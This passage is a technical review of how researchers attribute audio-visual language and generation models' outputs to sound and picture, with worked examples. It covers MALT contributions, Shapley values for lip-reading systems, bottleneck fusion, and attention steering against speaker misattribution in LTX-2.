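contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is removed and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. A component with an own value of 1 and a slope γ of −1.5 contributes −0.5 when the signal is intact and 1 when it is removed, although the component itself has not changed. In four text models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

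Nobody has tested this in audio-visual models. If it holds there, redistributed attention could explain part of the rise in video contribution after silencing, so the rise needn't mean that the model is using visual information to compensate for the missing audio.

MALT can be tested by checking whether the modality it gives the larger contribution is also the one whose removal lowers the logit more. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, black frames lowered the logit more than silence did for 464 of 543 words. MALT gave video the larger contribution for 97 per cent of these words, and audio the larger contribution for 54 per cent of the rest. The average of the two is 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing video and 50 to 55 per cent for scores based on attention. Some of the other agreement figures are less impressive than they look. The sign of video's contribution matched the effect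 of black frames for 93 per cent of words, but assuming that black frames always lower the logit would have been right for 94 per cent.

### Silence in MiniCPM-o

In MiniCPM-o 4.5, silencing the sound cut audio's contribution to sound words by 2.01 units, yet the logit rose by 2.98. Every other source contributed more, with the contributions of the prompt, earlier text and C(K) each rising by between 1.3 and 1.6. Removing both sound and picture raised the median logit from 106.75 to 129.38.

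The model evidently responds to the silence itself. For source words, replacing the sound with silence raised the logit by 1.20, whereas replacing it with quiet white noise lowered it by 2.15. The two should have had much the same effect if silence only removed evidence. For sound words, both raised the logit. With either replacement, the change in the logit therefore combines the loss of the original sound with the model's response to the new one.

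Cascone and colleagues measured the word's raw logit, but its margin over the runner-up would better show whether the word became more likely. MALT's contributions in this model have almost no correlation with the effects of removing the sound (0.03 when it is replaced with silence and 0.01 with noise), and these tests don't show whether MALT or the replacement is responsible for the mismatch.

### The position read and the origin of the information

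MALT's most important limit is that it credits the position where the model read the information, even if the information came from elsewhere. Jung and colleagues found that video tokens can already contain audio information by then, especially those they call cross-modal sinks.

In the earlier three-token example, a caption token gave a weight of 0.2 to a1, with the state (0.4, 1.6), and 0.8 to v2, with the state (1.4, 0.6). If the two numbers it receives are the logits of "car" and "siren", they divide like this:

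| Word | Read at a1 | Read at v2 | Originally from the sound | Originally from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "siren" | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "car" | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.20 |

MALT would attribute 60 per cent of the word "siren" to video, although all the information behind the word came from the soundtrack. The large video shares in the captioning results could therefore include some information from the audio.

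The swapped clips suggest that in five of the six models, caption words for heard events take the sound mostly from audio tokens. Video tokens' average contribution to these words was close to zero or slightly negative, and it should have been much larger if the words often took sound from video tokens. The averages may still hide some transfer, because a video token's sound content could raise the logit of "siren" while its picture content lowers it. Only in MiniCPM-o 4.5 did video tokens contribute a lot, and MALT can't show whether that contribution was transferred sound.

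A trace over several hops would continue where MALT stops, applying the same steps to v2's own state and tracing the 0.48 back to a1. Repeating this down to the first layer would give the share of each word that originated in the soundtrack. It would also show how much of that share arrived directly, how much through video tokens, and how much through earlier words of the caption. Attention rollout also follows these routes, but it gives the same result for every candidate word.

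Traces of this kind already exist for other models. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry the readout direction of a text model all the way back to the input embeddings in a single backward pass. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, studied models that reason about images in writing before they answer. They put the direct contribution of every token to every later token into a matrix W and add up routes of every length:

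R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

Here γ sets the weight given to longer routes. In one picture, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest route alone, and second by the sum of all routes. Another test measured how quickly a response becomes likely again as tokens are restored, starting with the highest-ranked. Leaving out the indirect routes lowered the score on this test from 0.610 to 0.470.

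The gain can be even larger in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traced text answers back through earlier turns and found 82 to 94 per cent of the true sources, compared with 11 to 38 per cent when tracing back only one step.

Neither study used sound, and Yuan and colleagues' matrix would need changing before it could trace cross-modal transfer. Because the matrix averages over layers, it allows routes that are impossible for tokens in the clip, such as a token passing on in layer 5 information it didn't receive until layer 20.

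The one partial check on audio-visual models comes from Cascone and colleagues, who also ran AttnLRP, an existing method that traces scores back to the language model's input, where sound and picture are still separate. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, it predicted the stronger modality as often as MALT did (91 per cent of words), and both methods favoured audio for every word about a heard event. This suggests that position and origin usually point to the same modality in that model's captions. But AttnLRP also gives credit for influencing where attention goes, and its scores accounted for only 19 per cent of the typical logit, so the comparison can't measure how much was transferred.

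### Shapley values for sound and lips

Another way to credit the original input is to remove parts of it in many combinations. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, treats each part as a player and averages the change it makes over every order in which the players could join. With two players, sound and picture, the value for the sound is

φ(A) = ½ [f(both) − f(picture only)] + ½ [f(sound only) − f(neither)]

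where f is the model's score for a word. Suppose the score for "dog" is 5 with the bark, the picture or both, and 0 with neither. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a simple removal test would give both zero. The Shapley value gives each 2.5.

Cascone and colleagues used this formula as a further check. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the sign of MALT's audio contribution matched that of the Shapley value for 95 per cent of words, up from 48 per cent when they only silenced the sound, but the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.48. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the signs matched for only 31 per cent of words, because averaging over orders doesn't make silence or black frames neutral.

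For n players, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that doesn't contain player i, and |C| is the group's size. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) applied Shapley values to six systems that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. The players were the individual audio and video features, and f was the log-probability of each transcribed token. They set missing features to zero and sampled 2,000 groups, because there were too many to evaluate them all. Audio's share is the sum of its absolute Shapley values divided by the sum for both modalities. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) had used the same measure to compare audio with text.

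With clean speech from LRS3, a set of TED talks, audio's share was 63 to 73 per cent in most of the systems. With noise ten times as powerful as the speech (−10 decibels), it fell to between 38 and 46 per cent. Four systems also had versions for LRS2, which consists of BBC programmes:

| System | Clean speech | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 46.0% |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 42.7% |
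| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 88.3% |

Auto-AVSR hardly adapts to noise, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to a component that combines audio and video using the same learned weights regardless of input quality. Whisper-Flamingo did adapt on LRS3, where audio's share of the contribution fell from 66 per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels to 40 per cent at −10. The researchers suggest that it favours audio on LRS2 because its video encoder had been tuned on LRS3.

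The balance can also shift within a sentence. In the 20 longest clean recordings, audio's share rose over the course of the transcript from 65 to 71 per cent in Whisper-Flamingo and from 63 to 72 per cent in Omni-AVSR. In AV-HuBERT, the share changed by less than three points. Early features contributed mostly to early words and late features to late words. This pattern was weaker in heavy noise but still present.

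Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret the audio share that remains at −10 decibels as a bias towards sound. They may be right, but the share is calculated from absolute values, so noise that makes the correct word less likely still adds to it. Sampling errors add to it too, because they can't cancel once the signs are removed. In the three systems built on a language model, which have equal numbers of audio and video features, such errors would pull the share towards 50 per cent. Reporting the signed totals next to the shares would show how much of the remaining audio contribution helps the transcription.

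## Models that keep audio and video in separate streams

Some models process audio and video in two streams with separate weights, and connect the streams only at links the designers chose. Researchers can move such a link to other layers, narrow it, bias it or switch it off. In Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, audio, video and text tokens go through the same attention blocks, so researchers have to work out afterwards where information crossed between them.

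### A few shared tokens

Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion*, built a model of this kind to classify video clips. It has 12 layers. Up to a chosen layer, the fusion layer, the tokens of each stream attend only to one another. After that, both streams can also attend to a few extra tokens, the bottleneck. If zᵢ stands for the tokens of stream i and b for the bottleneck tokens, each layer works in two steps:

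[zᵢ(l+1), bᵢ(l+1)] = layer([zᵢ(l), b(l)])

b(l+1) = average of b(audio) and b(video)

Each stream updates its own copy of the bottleneck tokens, and the model then averages the two copies. Video tokens can attend to the average only in the next layer, so audio information takes at least two layers to reach them.

Nagrani and colleagues trained models with the fusion layer set to each even number from 0 to 12, three times per setting, on about 20,000 clips from AudioSet. The streams exchange information from the start when the fusion layer is 0, and never when it is 12, where the model only averages their predictions. The bottleneck worked best with the fusion layer at 8, and ordinary cross-attention, where every token can attend to the whole other stream, worked best at 10. With exchange from the start, the bottleneck scored over 2 points higher in mean average precision than ordinary cross-attention,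 with less than half the computation. Scores with 4, 36, 64, 256 and 1,024 bottleneck tokens were all within 0.5 points of each other.

The benefit of the exchange itself varied between datasets (the figures are mean average precision for AudioSet and accuracy for the others):

| Dataset | Better single modality | Both, no exchange | Both, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (small training set) | 31.3 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
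| VGGSound | 52.3 | 63.3 | 64.1 |
| Epic-Kitchens | 40.7 | 37.9 | 43.4 |
| Kinetics | 79.4 | 77.0 | 80.8 |

On VGGSound, adding a second modality raised the score by 11 points without any exchange between the streams, and allowing the exchange added less than one more point. On Epic-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, averaging separate audio and video predictions scored lower than using video alone, but the exchange raised the score above that of video alone. The exchange probably didn't depend on precise timing, at least on AudioSet, since taking the sound and the frames from different parts of a clip had little effect on the score.

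Each fusion layer was tested in a separately trained model, so these results show which restrictions help a model learn, not where an unrestricted model exchanges information. A model with exchange in every layer could have learned to ignore it in the early ones, but it evidently didn't learn this well enough to match the restricted models. To find where a trained model exchanges information, researchers have to intervene on it after training, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues did when they located the exchange in the early-to-middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. That depth isn't comparable with Nagrani and colleagues' best fusion layer, 8 out of 12, because their model's first layer receives almost raw patches of picture and spectrogram, while Qwen2.5-Omni's language model receives tokens that have already passed through whole encoders.

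The speech recogniser in *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion* uses the same idea. Its decoder attends only to the audio features, so information from the speaker's lips can reach it only through the bottleneck.

### Generators with a two-way link

Many recent models that generate video with sound also have two streams. One is LTX-2, an open model from Lightricks with 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for audio (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026, *LTX-2*). It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. In every layer, the tokens of each stream attend to one another, then to the written prompt, then to the other stream. The model has no causal mask between the streams, so information can cross in both directions in the same layer.

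*DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) keeps the audio and video streams separate in the first half of the network and links them only in the second half, much like the models with a late fusion layer.

LTX-2 also lets users adjust the strength of the link. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the other stream's features and one without them, then exaggerates the difference:

prediction = with + s × (with − without)

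(A similar term strengthens the influence of the prompt.) HaCohen and colleagues set s to 3, so if a value is 1.0 with the other stream and 0.8 without it, the model uses 1.6. They report that a higher s improves the match between sound and picture. However, *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (Ma, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger guidance in another generator, MOVA, made sound and picture more coherent but weakened the audio stream.

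Attention maps need a different interpretation in such models because a video token's weights on the audio tokens alone add up to one, even if the token shows an empty wall unrelated to the sound. In Ovi, another two-stream generator, Ma and colleagues found that background video tokens attended strongly to the last audio token, while background audio tokens attended to random places in the picture. They added learned tokens to each link to give these background tokens something neutral to attend to.

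### The parrot and the pirate

Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026), in *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, studied what happens when a prompt assigns a sound to something other than its usual source. In their main example, a pirate stands on a dock with a parrot on his shoulder. The prompt specifies that only the parrot speaks ("We are lost at sea") and that the pirate stays silent. LTX-2 instead generated a speaking pirate with some of the parrot's features.

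The "triangle" consists of the links between text and video, text and audio, and audio and video. To examine the audio-video link, Polaczek and colleagues first added up each video token's attention to the audio tokens that contain speech. The total was high for tokens on the pirate's face and chest.

They then multiplied two attention matrices from neighbouring layers:

P(video to video) = P(VA, layer l) × P(AV, layer l+1)

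P(VA) holds the video tokens' attention to the audio tokens, and P(AV) holds the audio tokens' attention to the video tokens. Their product links pairs of video tokens through the audio tokens, as in attention rollout. When the researchers spread a total weight of 1 evenly over the parrot's tokens and multiplied it by this product, most of the weight ended up on the pirate's tokens.

Suppose there are only two video tokens and two audio tokens, with these weights:

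| Token | Speech | Silence | Parrot | Pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Pirate | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Speech | – | – | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Silence | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step from the parrot puts 0.5 on speech and 0.5 on silence. The second step puts 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 on the parrot and 0.65 on the pirate.

The product doesn't show that speech travels from the parrot to the pirate, although the result looks that way. Starting from the pirate instead puts a weight of 0.74 on the pirate, so most of the weight ends there either way. The same may be true of the real example, where the weight was spread thinly over the audio after the first step. When the weight is spread like that, the starting point hardly matters, and the product mainly shows that the audio attends to the pirate. The pirate also covers more of the picture than the parrot, so attention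 spread evenly over the picture would still favour him.

The product also reverses the usual order of the layers, putting the earlier layer on the left where ordinary rollout puts the later one. The parrot's tokens attend to the sound tokens in layer l, but the sound tokens don't attend to the pirate's tokens until layer l+1, which is too late to affect what the parrot's tokens received. The product therefore measures an association between regions, not a route that information takes through the layers. Swapping the two layers would give a real route, though it would run from the pirate through the sound to the parrot. If neighbouring layers have similar attention, the swap might barely change the numbers.

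### Removing the sound

LTX-2 also comes in a version without audio that has essentially the same video stream. Polaczek and colleagues gave both versions the same prompts. One prompt described a puppet speaking while its performer stays silent. The version with audio moved the lips of both, a mistake the version without audio did not make. With another prompt, a dog took on some of a cat's features only when the model also generated sound.

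Since the audio stream can affect the picture only through the audio-video link, this suggests that the link causes the errors. However, the evidence is selected pairs of clips, with no count of how often the errors disappeared. Training with sound may also have changed the video stream. A cleaner test would block only the link in the joint model. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with LTX-2 in *Beyond Co-Generation* and found that sound and picture matched much less well, but they didn't measure who appeared to be speaking.

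### Biasing the three links

Polaczek and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by changing the attention scores before softmax. They first generate the clip normally. A segmentation model outlines the parrot in it, which gives a mask m(V) that is 1 for the parrot's tokens and 0 elsewhere. The audio tokens' attention to the words for the sound gives a second mask, m(A), with values between 0 and 1. From these they calculate how well each pair of video and audio tokens agrees:

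G = m(V) m(A)ᵀ + (1 − m(V)) (1 − m(A))ᵀ

bias = −10 × (1 − G)

A parrot token and a moment of speech match, as do a pirate token and a moment of silence, so neither pair gets a penalty. A pirate token and a moment of speech get the full penalty of 10, which divides their weight by about 22,000 relative to an unpenalised pair and is close to a selective knockout. The method applies this penalty in both directions, in every layer and at every step. For links to text, it adds 0.5 to the scores of matching pairs, such as the parrot's tokens and the word "parrot", and subtracts 2 from those of conflicting pairs. The procedure takes about 2.5 times as long as normal generation.

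| Links biased | Who speaks | Pirate's appearance | Source-attribution score, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pirate | Parrot-like | 0.1216 |
| Text only | Pirate | Correct | 0.1140 |
| Audio-video only | Parrot | Parrot-like | 0.1302 |
| All three | Parrot | Correct | 0.1349 |

(The middle columns describe the pirate example.)

The scores cover 100 prompts with four random seeds each. Qwen3-Omni received each clip without the prompt and classified the sound as coming from the intended source, its competitor, both or neither. The score is the probability of "intended source only" divided by the total probability of the three answers that name a visible source.

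The full method gained only 0.0133, and the published scores have no error ranges. Even after steering, the judge gave about 87 per cent of that probability to the wrong source or to both. The judge itself may have made some of these errors. *Who Says What* (2026) found that an earlier model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, often assigned speech to the wrong person in videos with several speakers.

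People saw a much larger difference. Thirty participants each compared 16 pairs of clips, knowing which source the prompt intended. Leaving out ties, they preferred the full method in 79.2 per cent of votes on attribution, 82.9 per cent on appearance and 80.1 per cent on overall quality. These figures combine comparisons with four alternatives (unmodified LTX-2, the two partial methods and an adapted image method), so 79.2 per cent isn't the preference over the unmodified model alone. A preference also doesn't mean that the chosen clip was right, because a method could win every comparison by being slightly better and still usually show the wrong speaker.

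The choice of prompts also limits the conclusions. Polaczek and colleagues generated clips, kept the prompts that produced clear failures and wrote variations on them, so the scores don't measure how common the errors are in ordinary use. This selection could also make any change to the model look helpful, since some of the failures would have disappeared by chance. But biasing only the text links lowered the score, so change alone isn't enough to raise it. A random bias of the same strength on the audio-video link would be a better control.

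The attention maps improved far more than the scores. In a clip where a polar bear should speak instead of an expedition leader, the weight returning to the bear in the two-step product rose from 21.2 to 88.6 per cent. This increase mostly confirms that the bias was applied, because the product uses the attention weights that the bias changes.

### Missing position or learned association

Together, the clips without audio and the steering experiments are reasonable evidence that the audio-video link contributes to misattribution in LTX-2. The reason is less clear. Polaczek and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the model may have learned to associate speech with people. Second, audio tokens have a position in time but none in the picture. Video tokens have both, but the link uses only their position in time, so the position codes can't separate the parrot from the pirate in the same frame.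 They present this second cause as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it.

The model can generally still locate sounds despite the missing spatial positions. HaCohen and colleagues show attention maps that follow a moving vehicle and shift from one speaker to another. *OmniNFT* (2026) likewise found that the audio stream's attention highlights people speaking and other sound sources. Video tokens' hidden states can also carry location information, because attention within the video stream uses spatial positions. The link therefore seems to match sounds to sources by content, which fails when the prompt asks for an unusual source.

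A more direct test would use two similar people. If the prompt gives a line to the man on the left and an almost identical man stands on the right, a learned association between speech and people can't favour either. HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 sometimes confuses which character should speak a line. This fits the position hypothesis, though an error in interpreting the prompt could also explain it. Another test would supply the missing location. *Vorch-Human* (2026) does something similar when it animates people from a recording, using a gate that limits most of the sound's influence to a box around the active speaker. If a box corrected the parrot's speech as well as the full bias does, supplying the location would be enough to fix the problem, though the missing location might still not be the original cause.

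The two directions of the link also need separate tests, because Polaczek and colleagues biased both at once. Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found in *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal* that the audio stream's attention matches sounds to places in the picture better than the video stream's attention does. Training the weaker direction to imitate the stronger one reduced the timing error between sound and picture in LTX-2 from 0.804 to 0.752 on one benchmark. On another, the error fell from 0.424 to 0.406, a change well within the stated uncertainty of 0.05.

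Jung, Kim and colleagues found a similar imbalance by giving one stream a specific prompt, such as "guitar", and the other a general one, such as "musical instrument". In LTX-2.3, a later version, when only the sound stream received the specific prompt, the picture matched it 26 per cent as often as when both streams received it. When only the picture stream received the specific prompt, the sound matched it 70 per cent as often as when both did. If the same holds for the pirate, his image may affect his voice more than his voice affects his image.

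### Models with shared self-attention

Polaczek and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to models that process all modalities in one sequence. In LTX-2, when the bias keeps a pirate token from attending to speech, the token's attention weight moves to other audio tokens. In a shared sequence, the weight could move to picture or text tokens too, so the bias would also change how much sound the token receives overall. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the causal mask also blocks some of the return routes, and the model answers in text instead of generating the scene.

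The nearest existing test is Jung, Kim and colleagues' experiment on JavisDiT++, a generator with shared self-attention. Blocking attention between audio and video hardly changed how well the generated sound and picture matched. But the effect was also slight in JavisDiT, which has separate streams, so shared attention may not explain the result. The experiment measured whether the sound and picture matched in kind, such as a guitar sound with a picture of a guitar, but it didn't measure which of two visible characters makes the sound.

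Qwen2.5-Omni makes a related error when it assigns speech to the wrong person, and its audio tokens have no spatial position either. In *Who Says What*, drawing a red box around the active speaker helped the model match speech to the right person. The box may help by supplying the missing location information, but it may also help by making the speaker more conspicuous. Putting the same box around a silent person would show how much of the effect comes from drawing attention to a face.
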